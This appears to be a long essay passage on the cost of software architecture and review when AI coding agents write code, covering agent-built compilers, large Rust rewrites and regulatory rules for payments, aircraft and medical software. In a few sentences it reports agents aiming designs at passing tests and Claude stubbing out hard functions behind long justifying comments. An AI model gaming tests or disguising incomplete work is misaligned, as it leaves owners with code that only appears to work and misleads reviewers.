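Suppose a company that sells only in the United States needs a billing program. In the plain-number design, every price is stored as a number of cents, and about 60 places in the code add, compare or print prices themselves. In the money-module design, one part of the program, called a module, stores each amount with its currency and does all the adding, comparing and printing. Both programs send correct invoices and pass the same 500 tests, which are all in dollars.

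Two years later the company starts selling in Japan. The yen has no cents, so the program stores a charge of ¥5,000 as 5,000. In the plain-number design, any invoice code that still divides by 100 shows ¥50, and the revenue report adds 5,000 yen to 5,000 cents and gets a meaningless 10,000. Someone has to find and fix all 60 places, whereas with the money module they would change the module and perhaps two places outside it.

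Suppose the money module takes 10 extra hours to build at the start. Adding yen then takes 12 hours with the module and 60 with the plain-number design. The module also makes mistakes less likely. If whoever does the work overlooks one place in a hundred, the chance of missing at least one is 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) when 60 places need changing, but only 3% when three do. If a miss leads to a batch of wrong invoices costing $5,000, the module avoids an expected loss of about $2,100.

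| | Engineers at $120 an hour | Agents at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the money module at the start | $1,200 | $100 |
| Work saved if the company adds a currency | $5,760 | $480 |
| Expected loss avoided if the company adds a currency | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Chance of a new currency at which the module breaks even | 15% | 4% |

When engineers do the work, the plain-number design is better value if the chance of needing a new currency is below 15%, as it is for a company that will only ever sell in Ohio. With agents the threshold falls to 4%, because they make the extra work cheaper but don't reduce the cost of a wrong invoice. Cheaper labor therefore makes it sensible to prepare for less likely changes.

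The right choice depends on the company's plans, which aren't in the code or the tests. An engineer who hears at lunch that the company is hiring in Tokyo will build the module. An agent would probably build it too if someone mentioned Tokyo, since programmers have long advised storing a currency with every amount. But someone has to realize that the hiring plan matters to the billing code, and companies pay engineers partly to do that.

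### Likely changes and the programmer's understanding

David Parnas set out the principle behind the money module in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example is a program that makes an index by taking lines of text, repeatedly moving the first word of each line to the end, and sorting all the resulting versions alphabetically. One way to divide the program is by step, with separate parts to read, shift, sort and print. Each part then works directly on the stored lines, so a change to the storage format affects almost every part. Parnas preferred to begin by listing the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and to hide each one inside a single part. A new storage format then changes only the part that stores the lines.

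Parnas also pointed out that the two divisions could produce the same running program. No test of that program could tell them apart, but they would still differ for the people who read and change the code. An obvious weakness of the method is that the list of likely changes may be wrong, and effort spent hiding a decision that never changes is wasted.

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding. People who have it can explain how the program relates to the world, explain why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand fits in. Naur thought the code and its documentation could not fully record that understanding.

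Naur's main example was a compiler that one team had written and another team was extending. The new team had the full documentation, the annotated code and the original team's advice, but it still proposed patches that ignored features of the compiler's structure that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later worked on the compiler without that advice. Some ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

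Coding agents are often in the new team's position, because each session usually starts with only the text. Osmani (2026) similarly warns in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that much of what a team knows about an old codebase lies outside its files, and that unsupervised agents may produce code that works but has the wrong design.

Unlike Naur's teams, agents can reread a great deal of documentation for every task, and writing more down seems to help them. In May 2025 Microsoft began trying GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the millions of lines of code behind its .NET platform. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, the agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% with proper setup instructions. But the reasons behind a design are much harder to write down than setup instructions, which are the easiest part of a team's knowledge to record.

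### The C compiler that agents wrote for $20,000

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a test of how much agents could build with little supervision. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with none in charge, wrote a C compiler from scratch. Each agent chose a task, claimed it by writing a small file so that the others would choose something else, did the work, merged it with theirs, and started again in a fresh session.

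After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including one designed to break GCC, the standard free C compiler. The agents had no internet access.

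Carlini made several of the main design decisions. The compiler had to depend on no outside code, be compatible with GCC, and support several kinds of processor. It also had to translate each program into an intermediate form that assigns each variable only once, which makes optimizations easier to add. Carlini left the details to the agents and worked mostly on their tests and environment. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest, so that each agent could work on a different bug. Other agents had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* includes the reaction that an engineer had needed to redesign the tests constantly.

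Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all of its optimizations off. It had no reliable assembler or linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. One stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took more than 60, so GCC compiled that stage instead. Carlini judged the compiler's own Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's.

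The most important limitation for architecture is that new features and bug fixes often broke things that already worked. Near the end, Carlini added stricter automatic checks that every change had to pass, but the breakages continued. Carlini also tried hard to remove several of the other limitations, without full success.

A simple model shows why this can stop a project. Suppose each change breaks b other things on average, and each repair is itself a change that breaks b more. A new feature then takes

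> 1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b) changes

If each change, including a repair, requires b further repairs on average, a feature takes 1.25 changes when b is 0.2 and five when b is 0.8. If b reaches 1, the repairs never end. Good tests catch each breakage before users do, but they don't lower b. Architecture can lower it by limiting how many parts a change affects. Carlini gives no figure for b, and a hard-to-test feature could cause similar trouble in a well-designed program.

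Carlini wrote that $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, let alone with a team. He is surely right. At $120 an hour, that sum pays for about 167 hours, or four weeks, and few engineers could write a working compiler of 100,000 lines in that time. But the comparison is fair only if the engineer would have delivered the same thing.

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He called the project a milestone and was impressed that the agents had kept the whole system's structure coherent. The first major change laid out a classic compiler design, and the main parts came with very good design documents. Lattner compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, before years of refinement.

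Lattner also thought that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, where a person would have built something more general, and concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. Lattner saw support for this in its list of reported bugs. The design was not new either. Claude had learned from GCC and from LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang, and Lattner thought it had in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. Lattner did not object to this, having learned from GCC too, but it means that the agents were following a design that experts had spent decades working out.

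Carlini's $20,000 therefore bought a working first version of a well-understood kind of program. Anyone who needs a C compiler can use GCC or Clang for free, so this one has little practical value, whatever it would have cost to write by hand. The comparison with GCC's 37-year history is also misleading. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, pointed out in reactions collected by InfoQ that GCC already worked for the C language of 1987, and that its developers spent the later years keeping up with new versions of the language, new processors and new ways of optimizing. A good architecture would have made that later work easier.

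This limit may not last. Carlini gave the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. Most could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The one Opus 4.6 wrote compiled Linux, and stronger models have come out since.

### Rewrites with the old program as a guide

Agents have since rebuilt large programs that people rely on. The two best-documented cases are Bun and the software that runs GitHub's coding agent, Copilot.

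In the 11-day translation of Bun, the design already existed. Sumner wanted the Rust version to look like a line-by-line copy of the old code, with the same architecture, so that the team could still maintain it. He talked with Claude for about three hours about how to translate the old code's patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other agents. The old tests carried over unchanged because they were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, and so didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in. By Sumner's account, anyone who understands the old code understands the new, so a faithful copy also preserves the understanding that Naur described.

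The agents did change one part of the architecture. The old code was a single unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 separately compiled parts so the new version would build faster. Rust does not allow circular dependencies between such parts, and the old code had many. Agents wrote a plan for where each piece of code should go, then moved the code. This exposed about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies of Claude then fixed. The agents were good at restructuring when a person had set the goal and the Rust compiler could check every step.

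The existing tests missed some problems, including a temporary value of 64 that an agent left where the old code had used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects went over the new limit. The translation also did not cover some of the hardest machinery. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust*, an account of a similar project, points out that Bun's JavaScript engine is separate C++ code that was never part of the job.

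The new version is in real use. Willison (2026) found its version number inside an ordinary installation of Claude Code, as Sumner had said.

GitHub's project changed more of the design. The old Copilot runtime, which manages the agent's sessions and tools, relied on Node.js, a separate program for running JavaScript. GitHub wanted software in six other languages to be able to load the runtime directly, but the old design hindered this. Toub (2026), who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that it would have been unaffordable before agents. In about 14.5 weeks, agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, estimates that the project took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time.

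At $120 an hour, Toub's three weeks add $14,400, for a total of about $134,000. Toub estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Four engineers for one year would cost $960,000, about seven times as much. The real saving is smaller, because teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code connecting the runtime to other languages (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). Even another 1,000 hours of their time would bring the total only to about $254,000.

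People made the main choices here too. They replaced one component at a time and released the product 135 times during the work. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), they merged the work in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. That averages more than 6,000 lines per pull request, and Jovanović notes that no person read all of the new code. After each step, they could check in the running product whether the new component behaved like the old one.

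Other projects combined one person's design with somebody else's tests. Chacon had wanted a version of Git, the version-control program, that other programs could load as a library for 15 years, and describes in *Grit* how agents rewrote it that way. Git's own test suite defined what the library had to do. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who moved part of a JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. The developer decided what to translate, in what order, and what the new code should look like, and required its output to be byte-for-byte identical to the old program's.

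The best evidence that agents can manage without an existing design comes from Lopopolo's team at OpenAI. Lopopolo reports that Codex generated the product's initial structure from a small set of templates and wrote the first version of the instructions for later agents. The three engineers on the original team each averaged 3.5 merged pull requests a day, and the pace rose over time. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's architecture must soon collapse. But the program was only five months old, and engineers steered the agents throughout.

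### If a rewrite is cheap, does the first design matter?

Cheap rewrites are the strongest reason to care less about architecture. An owner with a poor design can keep patching it or rewrite it, and will choose whichever costs less, so the price of a rewrite limits how much a bad design can cost. For Bun, that limit fell from about $720,000 to $165,000. If agents could rebuild the billing system for $500, the owner would have little reason to spend $1,200 of an engineer's time preparing it for yen.

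The lower price of writing code is already changing how companies design software. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Engineer's Codex lists several large companies that have recently done it. One is Shopify, which chose to maintain separate iPhone and Android apps that used to share most of their code. Sharing made sense when writing everything twice cost too much.

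But a rewrite needs a description of what the new program must do, and the old program is only a partial guide. Engineer's Codex points out that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behavior. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, recalls moving the blogging program DasBlog to a newer version of Microsoft's web software. Old web addresses and users' existing passwords still had to work. The billing company would face the same problem with two years of stored invoices, none of which records a currency.

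Copying an old program also doesn't help with a need the program never met, so a perfect copy of the plain-number system would still print ¥50. The first design therefore matters less than it used to in a program with good tests, little stored data and few outside users. In a program that thousands of others depend on, replacing the code may be only a small part of the work.

### Testing agents on design

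Tests can catch an architectural fault once it affects what the program does. SpecBench's hidden tests caught one in the agent's database, which kept no shared record of its columns. A money module that nobody needs yet would not change the result of such a test.

Some design rules can be written as tests. A short program can check that no file outside the money module divides an amount by 100, and reject any change that breaks the rule. In the Bun project, Rust enforced one such rule automatically by banning circular dependencies. Reviewing agents can enforce rules that are harder to state exactly. When Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty ones and writing long comments to excuse workarounds, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

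Agents follow design rules less reliably when nothing enforces them. In most of the runs in Ma's experiment where agents used the tests, the demonstration app did some of the work that belonged in the reusable library they had been asked to build, even though the instructions stated the design requirement.

Conversely, very different designs can get good scores. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used a language model to translate the command-line version of Codex from 648,000 lines of Rust in 65 parts into 41,000 lines of Python in 28 parts. They used scores on public benchmarks to guide the improvements. These scores measure how well each version completes tasks, but not how much it would cost to extend.

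The .NET trial suggests that agents' judgement is weakest on architecture. The team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. Cleaning up or removing code succeeded most often, at 84.7%, and improving performance least often, at 54.5%. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent did well on clearly defined mechanical work but struggled with architectural judgement. This was the team's impression, not a finding from a controlled comparison, and the models used are now out of date.

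SWE-Lancer's management tasks test choice more directly, by having models pick between proposals for a job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same proposal as the real manager 47% of the time. If each job had four proposals, a random choice would match the manager's 25% of the time, so the model had some judgement, but far less than the managers by the managers' own standard. OpenAI's later score for GPT-5.3-Codex covers only the coding tasks, so it doesn't show whether models have become better at choosing.

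Choosing a proposal is also easier than coming up with one, and most of these proposals were for repairs to an app that already had an architecture. A more serious limitation is that the answer key shows only what the managers chose at the time, not how those choices worked out. A model could therefore match every manager's choice and still pick designs that are hard to change two years later.

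## Regulated software: audit, records and liability

In some industries, a company may not sell or use a program, however good its design, until it can document how it developed and checked the code.

Suppose two companies write identical code for calculating insulin doses. One has a list of requirements, links from each requirement to its code and tests, and a record of who reviewed and approved every change. The other has only the code and a test suite that passes. Medical regulators will let only the first company sell its program.

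The program without records still has value because its owner can create them. If that takes 1,000 hours at $120 an hour and delays the launch by three months, at a cost of $20,000 a month, the program is worth $180,000 less than the same program with records. Premise 2 is therefore false for these owners.

The regulator has reason to keep the undocumented program off the market even if it would treat patients just as well, because the regulator doesn't know that it would. The passing tests cover only some of the situations patients will be in, so the regulator has to judge the others by how carefully the company worked.

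### What auditors look for

Auditors want to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace any piece of code back to its requirement. Engineers call this traceability. In the shop's case, an auditor could start from the promise of free shipping and find both the line that compares the total with 50 and the test that enters a $50 order.

Such links can also help the owner. In the shop's clumsy fix, links from the shipping rule to both 50s would have shown whoever lowered the threshold that both needed changing. But most traceability tools would not have helped. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites a survey in which most tools linked a requirement to a test or a whole module, not to particular lines.

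Auditors also check that someone other than the author reviewed the code, that every change followed a set procedure, and that a named person answers for the result. For payment software, the procedure in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* includes tests, but it also requires a reason for the change, a note of its effect on security, documented approval, and a way to recover if the change fails.

Agents make traceability more important, because an auditor can ask an engineer why a line is there but can't question the agent session that wrote it. Teams usually keep the links between requirements and code in spreadsheets or separate tools, which go out of date as the code changes. *ReqToCode* (2026) argues that agents make this worse by producing more code, and proposes building the links into the codebase itself.

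Agents might also reduce the work of traceability by recording the links as they write. In *TraceDev* (2026), one of five cooperating agents maintained a map of requirements, designs and code while the others worked, and the system did better than two other multi-agent systems on 125 feature descriptions. But *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) reports that AI-written code typically has no explicit links, and that earlier research suggests teams can't yet rely on agents to add them accurately. A wrong link can do more harm than a missing one, because someone who trusts it will check the wrong code.

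### Payments, aircraft and medical devices

The main standards in these three industries allow AI-written code. They differ in how far automated checks can replace a human reader and in what a passing test suite contributes.

| | Payments (PCI DSS) | Aircraft (DO-178C) | Medical devices (IEC 62304 and FDA rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI-written code forbidden? | No | No | No |
| Can automated checks replace a human reader? | Yes, but a person must approve the release | Only if the team first shows that the tool is reliable enough | Partly: the maker chooses many of its methods but must document them |
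| What do passing tests contribute? | Evidence that a change has not harmed security | Results for each requirement, and a measure of how much code the tests ran | Results linked to each requirement and each safety measure |

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card data. Rule 6.2.3, reproduced in WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production*, requires them to review all custom code for security weaknesses before release. The review may be manual, automated or both. Rule 6.2.3.1, in WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, applies only to manual reviews. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the change. A person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither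 wrote nor reviewed the code.

The rule about who may review code therefore doesn't apply to a company that replaces its human reviewers with automated tools. A person must still approve each change, and WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* requires the company to separate people's roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A team that followed StrongDM's ban on human code review could probably meet these rules if someone with authority signed off on the releases.

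If the company uses manual review, it has to decide who counts as the author of the agent's code. If the agent is the author, two people are enough, because the engineer who gave it the task can review the code and a manager can approve it. If the engineer is the author, the company needs three people. The security testing firm atsec's policy for its own work, given in PCI SSC's *The AI Exchange*, is that AI tools are not authors and that the human author is responsible for everything produced with them. The official answers in PCI SSC's *All FAQs*, with entries up to August 2026, don't address who counts as the author.

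The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, has also issued non-binding principles for using AI. Agents may write, test and deploy payment software, but a human should be involved in the process. An AI system can't accept responsibility, so it shouldn't give management approval, and one individual should answer for what it does. Where possible, companies should log the agent's instructions and reasoning. The council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) sets similar limits for auditors. AI can help to review documents and draft reports, but a human assessor makes the final decision.

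Aviation authorities are stricter. DO-178C, the guidance they accept for aircraft software, grades programs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers write tests from the requirements and, at the higher levels, measure which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. Passing tests are therefore much better evidence for premise 1 under DO-178C than in an ordinary project.

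The standard also requires verification by people who did not write the software, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. A tool can do some of this checking, but if nobody verifies its output, the team must first qualify the tool by proving that it is fit for that use. Language models would be hard to qualify because they can give different answers to the same request.

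Machine-generated code can still go through this process. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes drone software, partly generated by tools, that its developers checked against the rules for level B. They measured test coverage, analyzed the code without running it, and used formal verification to look for memory faults. Closing the gaps in coverage took careful planning and several rounds of tests. DO-178C also requires a coding standard. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used a tool to check code from several models and count violations of MISRA C++, a set of rules for safety-critical programs. An agent could run the same tool and correct many violations before anyone saw the code.

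For medical devices, the international standard IEC 62304 requires developers to carry out and record activities such as planning, writing requirements, designing the architecture, verifying the code and controlling changes. Most devices that contain AI reach the American market through the 510(k) process. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This comparison of devices doesn't depend directly on who wrote the code.

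### Whether a second AI counts as an independent reviewer

Under these rules, independence mainly means that the reviewer is not the author, which does not settle whether the reviewer would miss the same faults. Rule 6.2.3.1 refers to "individuals" and "personnel", so an AI reviewer presumably counts as an automated check, however different it is from the agent that wrote the code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the mistakes of two models from the same family are not independent either, because the models share training data and blind spots. If an author and a reviewer each overlook 45% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, about 20% of faults will get past both. If they always overlook the same faults, 45% will get past both, and the reviewer adds nothing. The paper says this problem arises when the reviewer has no specification and can only compare the code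 with itself.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much review by a different model adds. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude in a fresh session and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed the work about equally well but found partly different errors. One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. Song also found no clear benefit from giving reviewers the original request. That is weak evidence against the argument about specifications, because a careful reader could find many planted errors without seeing the request.

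Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models on mistakes that agents had made on their own. They took 90 changes to the web framework Django that had passed the original tests. After applying stronger tests and checking the results, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every change at three levels of effort, and they could run the code and write their own tests. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. No combination of model and effort accepted fewer than 45%. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

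The reviewers' true figures may be better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report may not have required what the stronger tests checked. Two authors are affiliated with Trust My Bot, which uses AI review to control which code gets through, so they had little reason to make AI review look bad.

An imperfect reviewer can still be well worth paying for. Opus's reviews cost about nine cents each on average, compared with $240 for the two-hour human review in the worked example. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests reject about one in six passing Django changes. Out of 1,000 such changes, about 167 would be wrong, and Opus at high effort would accept about 75 of those. For roughly $100, its reviews would reduce the share of wrong code among the accepted changes from 17% to about 9%. A company whose failures cost $50,000 each would still want further checks.

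Public data can't yet show how often an agent and its AI reviewer miss the same fault in ordinary projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that the records rarely name the underlying models and that nobody knows all the defects.

Human reviewers share blind spots too, and the rules don't require anyone to measure how many faults those reviewers miss. A company could plant 200 faults, have its AI reviewer look for them, and show the auditor how many it found. That might be better evidence about the code than a note that an engineer had looked at it, but it would not provide a person who can answer for the decision to release.

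### Can anyone audit code that nobody read?

Stanford Law School argues that existing audits don't fit software like StrongDM's. If a customer asked how the product was made, an honest company would answer that AI agents wrote it, other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and the score was high enough. No industry standard defines what score is high enough. No audit method covers this kind of testing, and buyers' checklists don't cover whether the writing and testing agents share blind spots. Insurers have no category for it. Companies still sell the software under the disclaimers they used when engineers reviewed every line.

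Medical software consultants at Innolitics are more optimistic in *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026). They point out that an engineer's code doesn't comply with IEC 62304 by itself either, because compliance depends on the evidence around the code. They say the FDA receives that evidence and never sees the code. The industry also once assumed that the FDA would reject software developed in short cycles or software without a screen, but the agency has cleared both.

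Innolitics gives the example of a made-up team of heart specialists who have used AI to write a program that detects early heart failure. The program works on their data but has no documentation and handles errors badly. Innolitics would first write down what the program must accept and produce, what could go wrong, and how to limit the harm. It would keep most of the original program but replace insecure outside components, and add code around it to reject bad input, catch crashes, and check that each result is plausible. It would then test the whole system and link every requirement to a safety measure and a passing test.

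The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Innolitics's own rules for working with agents require someone to review each change against set criteria and sign off on it, even if it passes the tests. Its argument therefore supports the weaker claim that AI-written code can be equivalent when people review it. Stanford Law School's commentary is about code that nobody reviews, but it goes too far in claiming that no regulatory framework addresses this way of working. PCI DSS already allows automated code review, while DO-178C would require far more than a satisfaction score.

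Documented cases of AI-written code in cleared devices are scarce. Innolitics names none, although one may exist, since public summaries often leave out how a team worked. It counts 963 cleared software devices that use AI, but that figure covers AI in the products, not AI used to write their code. The UpDoc device that the FDA cleared in June 2026 is also an example of AI in the product. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc describes it as the first cleared software device in which large language models deal directly with patients.

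The closest thing to a rejected case is a drug manufacturer that the FDA cited in April 2026 for relying improperly on AI. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first such citation. The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records, and had sold drugs without first proving that its process worked reliably. Staff told inspectors that they hadn't known about this requirement because the agent hadn't mentioned it. The FDA required an authorized person from the company's quality unit to review and approve the agents' output, but didn't object to the use of AI as such.

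### What the records cost

Innolitics also sells this service and guarantees clearance for some products, so it has a reason to make the process sound manageable. It doesn't say what the evidence costs, and that cost can greatly reduce the percentage saved by using an agent. In the earlier example of a $20 agent change, the engineer's version cost $960 and the agent's cost $260 including two hours of human review and repair, a saving of 73%. If the change also needs eight hours of work on records, whoever wrote the code, the totals become $1,920 and $1,220. The saving is still $700, but that is only 36% of the engineer's total.

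Agents can also draft the records. If they did so for another $20 and a person spent three hours checking the drafts, the agent's total would fall to $640, a saving of two-thirds. Regulated companies could gain more from agents than unregulated ones because they have much more paperwork to automate. The agents at secunet, for example, wrote formal proofs as well as code. But the drug company also had agents write its records, and it received a warning letter because nobody who knew the rules had checked them.

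These figures are also relevant to premise 3, which is about what engineers are paid for. The rules require people to review some kinds of work, approve releases and answer for them, but they don't require people to write the code. A regulated company could employ fewer people to write software, but it would still have to pay people who understand the code well enough to approve it.

### Liability under European law

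Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if unreviewed code failed. For many injuries to consumers in Europe, it would be the company that sold the product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

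Suppose a company sells a smart thermostat and lets AI agents release updates that nobody reads. An update turns off the heating during a cold week, pipes burst in a customer's home, and the repairs cost €20,000. The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. The company would therefore be just as liable if an engineer had written the update and three others had reviewed it.

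The company has few defenses. It can escape liability if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge available, but not if it simply failed to look. It can't argue that the defect arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. An "as is" clause in the contract doesn't limit the customer's claim, and neither does another company's mistake that contributed to the damage. The directive also covers makers of defective components, but the AI company probably wouldn't count as one, because the model that wrote the update isn't part of the thermostat.

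Records matter because the company may need them to show that its product was not defective. If the customer's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence. If 40 customers each claim €20,000 and good records would defeat ten of the claims, the records are worth €200,000 to the company. Logs of an agent's work could help the company, but they could also hurt it by showing that the agent reported a problem and nobody read the report.

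The directive covers only harm to individuals, who can claim for death, injury, property damage, and lost or corrupted data, but not for property or data they use only for work. A business that loses money because its access-control software failed would have to rely on its contract or on other law, where the disclaimers that Stanford Law School criticizes may still protect the seller. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

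### Europe's security rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026 and covers products regardless of release date, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). A company that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

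The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products must then have security suited to their risks, secure default settings, and no known exploitable weaknesses, according to Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). Manufacturers must deal with new weaknesses throughout the product's life, and some products will need an outside assessment before sale, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. The Act's list of important products, which face stricter assessment, includes software that manages privileged access to computer systems, such as StrongDM's.

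Recent amendments haven't changed these dates. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (July 2026) corrects only the German text. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* describes a provision, in effect since August, that links the security requirement in the EU's AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act. The provision concerns products that are AI systems, not ordinary software that an AI wrote.

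The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't forbid AI-written code or require a person to read it, and automated scans can find many known weaknesses. The reporting deadlines could still be hard on a company whose staff have never read its code. The company can send the first warning without understanding the fault, but the final report has to describe the weakness and the fix. An agent could probably draft that report within minutes, but the company would need someone who could tell whether it was right.

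## Costs that build up when nobody reviews the code

A company that merges agents' code without reading it can do well for months, because each change is small and passes its tests. But the changes leave problems that make later work harder.

If every unreviewed change made all later changes 0.1% more expensive, the first would add only two cents to the next $20 change, and nobody would reject it for that. But after 1,500 such changes, about as many as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made in five months, a $20 change would cost about $90, and the whole series would have cost $69,600 instead of $30,000. The 0.1% is invented, and careless engineers would add the same costs, but they would take years, and somebody would probably notice along the way.

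Tests catch some of these costs much better than others.

| What builds up | Example from the online shop | Would the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | Two agents write the free-shipping threshold into two different files | No. Both copies work until someone changes only one |
| Regressions | A change to discount codes breaks shipping fees | Yes, if a test covers shipping fees |
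| Lost understanding | Nobody knows why orders to Alaska skip a step | No |
| Security holes | A customer can see someone else's order by changing a number in the web address | Only if somebody wrote a test that tries it |

A regression that tests catch only needs to be fixed, but one they miss does more harm because later work builds on it. In SWE-Maintain, for example, an agent copied its own faulty code into a second place.

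### A short burst of speed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users add, matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. For example, if complexity rose 50% in the adopting projects and 6% in the others, this method would attribute a rise of about 42% to Cursor.

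In the first month, developers in the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison predicted, but the gain was gone after two months. SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. Duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for codebase size, adopting projects had no more warnings than the others, but their code was still about 9% more complex.

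The researchers also estimated that complexity and warnings slow down later work, and they describe a cycle in which early speed leads to a maintenance burden. But by their figures, this can't be the main reason the gain in speed disappeared, because complexity would have had to increase about threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel it. They think it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files.

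A 42% rise in complexity doesn't mean 42% more upkeep, since complexity was a poor predictor of trouble in the CodeThread experiment. Even if upkeep rose by 42%, the agent could still be the better buy. In the earlier worked example, an unreviewed agent change came out $940 ahead of the engineer's before any extra failures, and the added upkeep would reduce that lead by $420 over five years.

The study didn't record whether anyone reviewed the code, so it can't show the effect of skipping review. Half of the projects that adopted the tools had three contributors or fewer, and the tools date from mid-2024 to mid-2025. He et al. suggest that companies that require review and testing might avoid much of the buildup.

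### Agents that keep extending their own code

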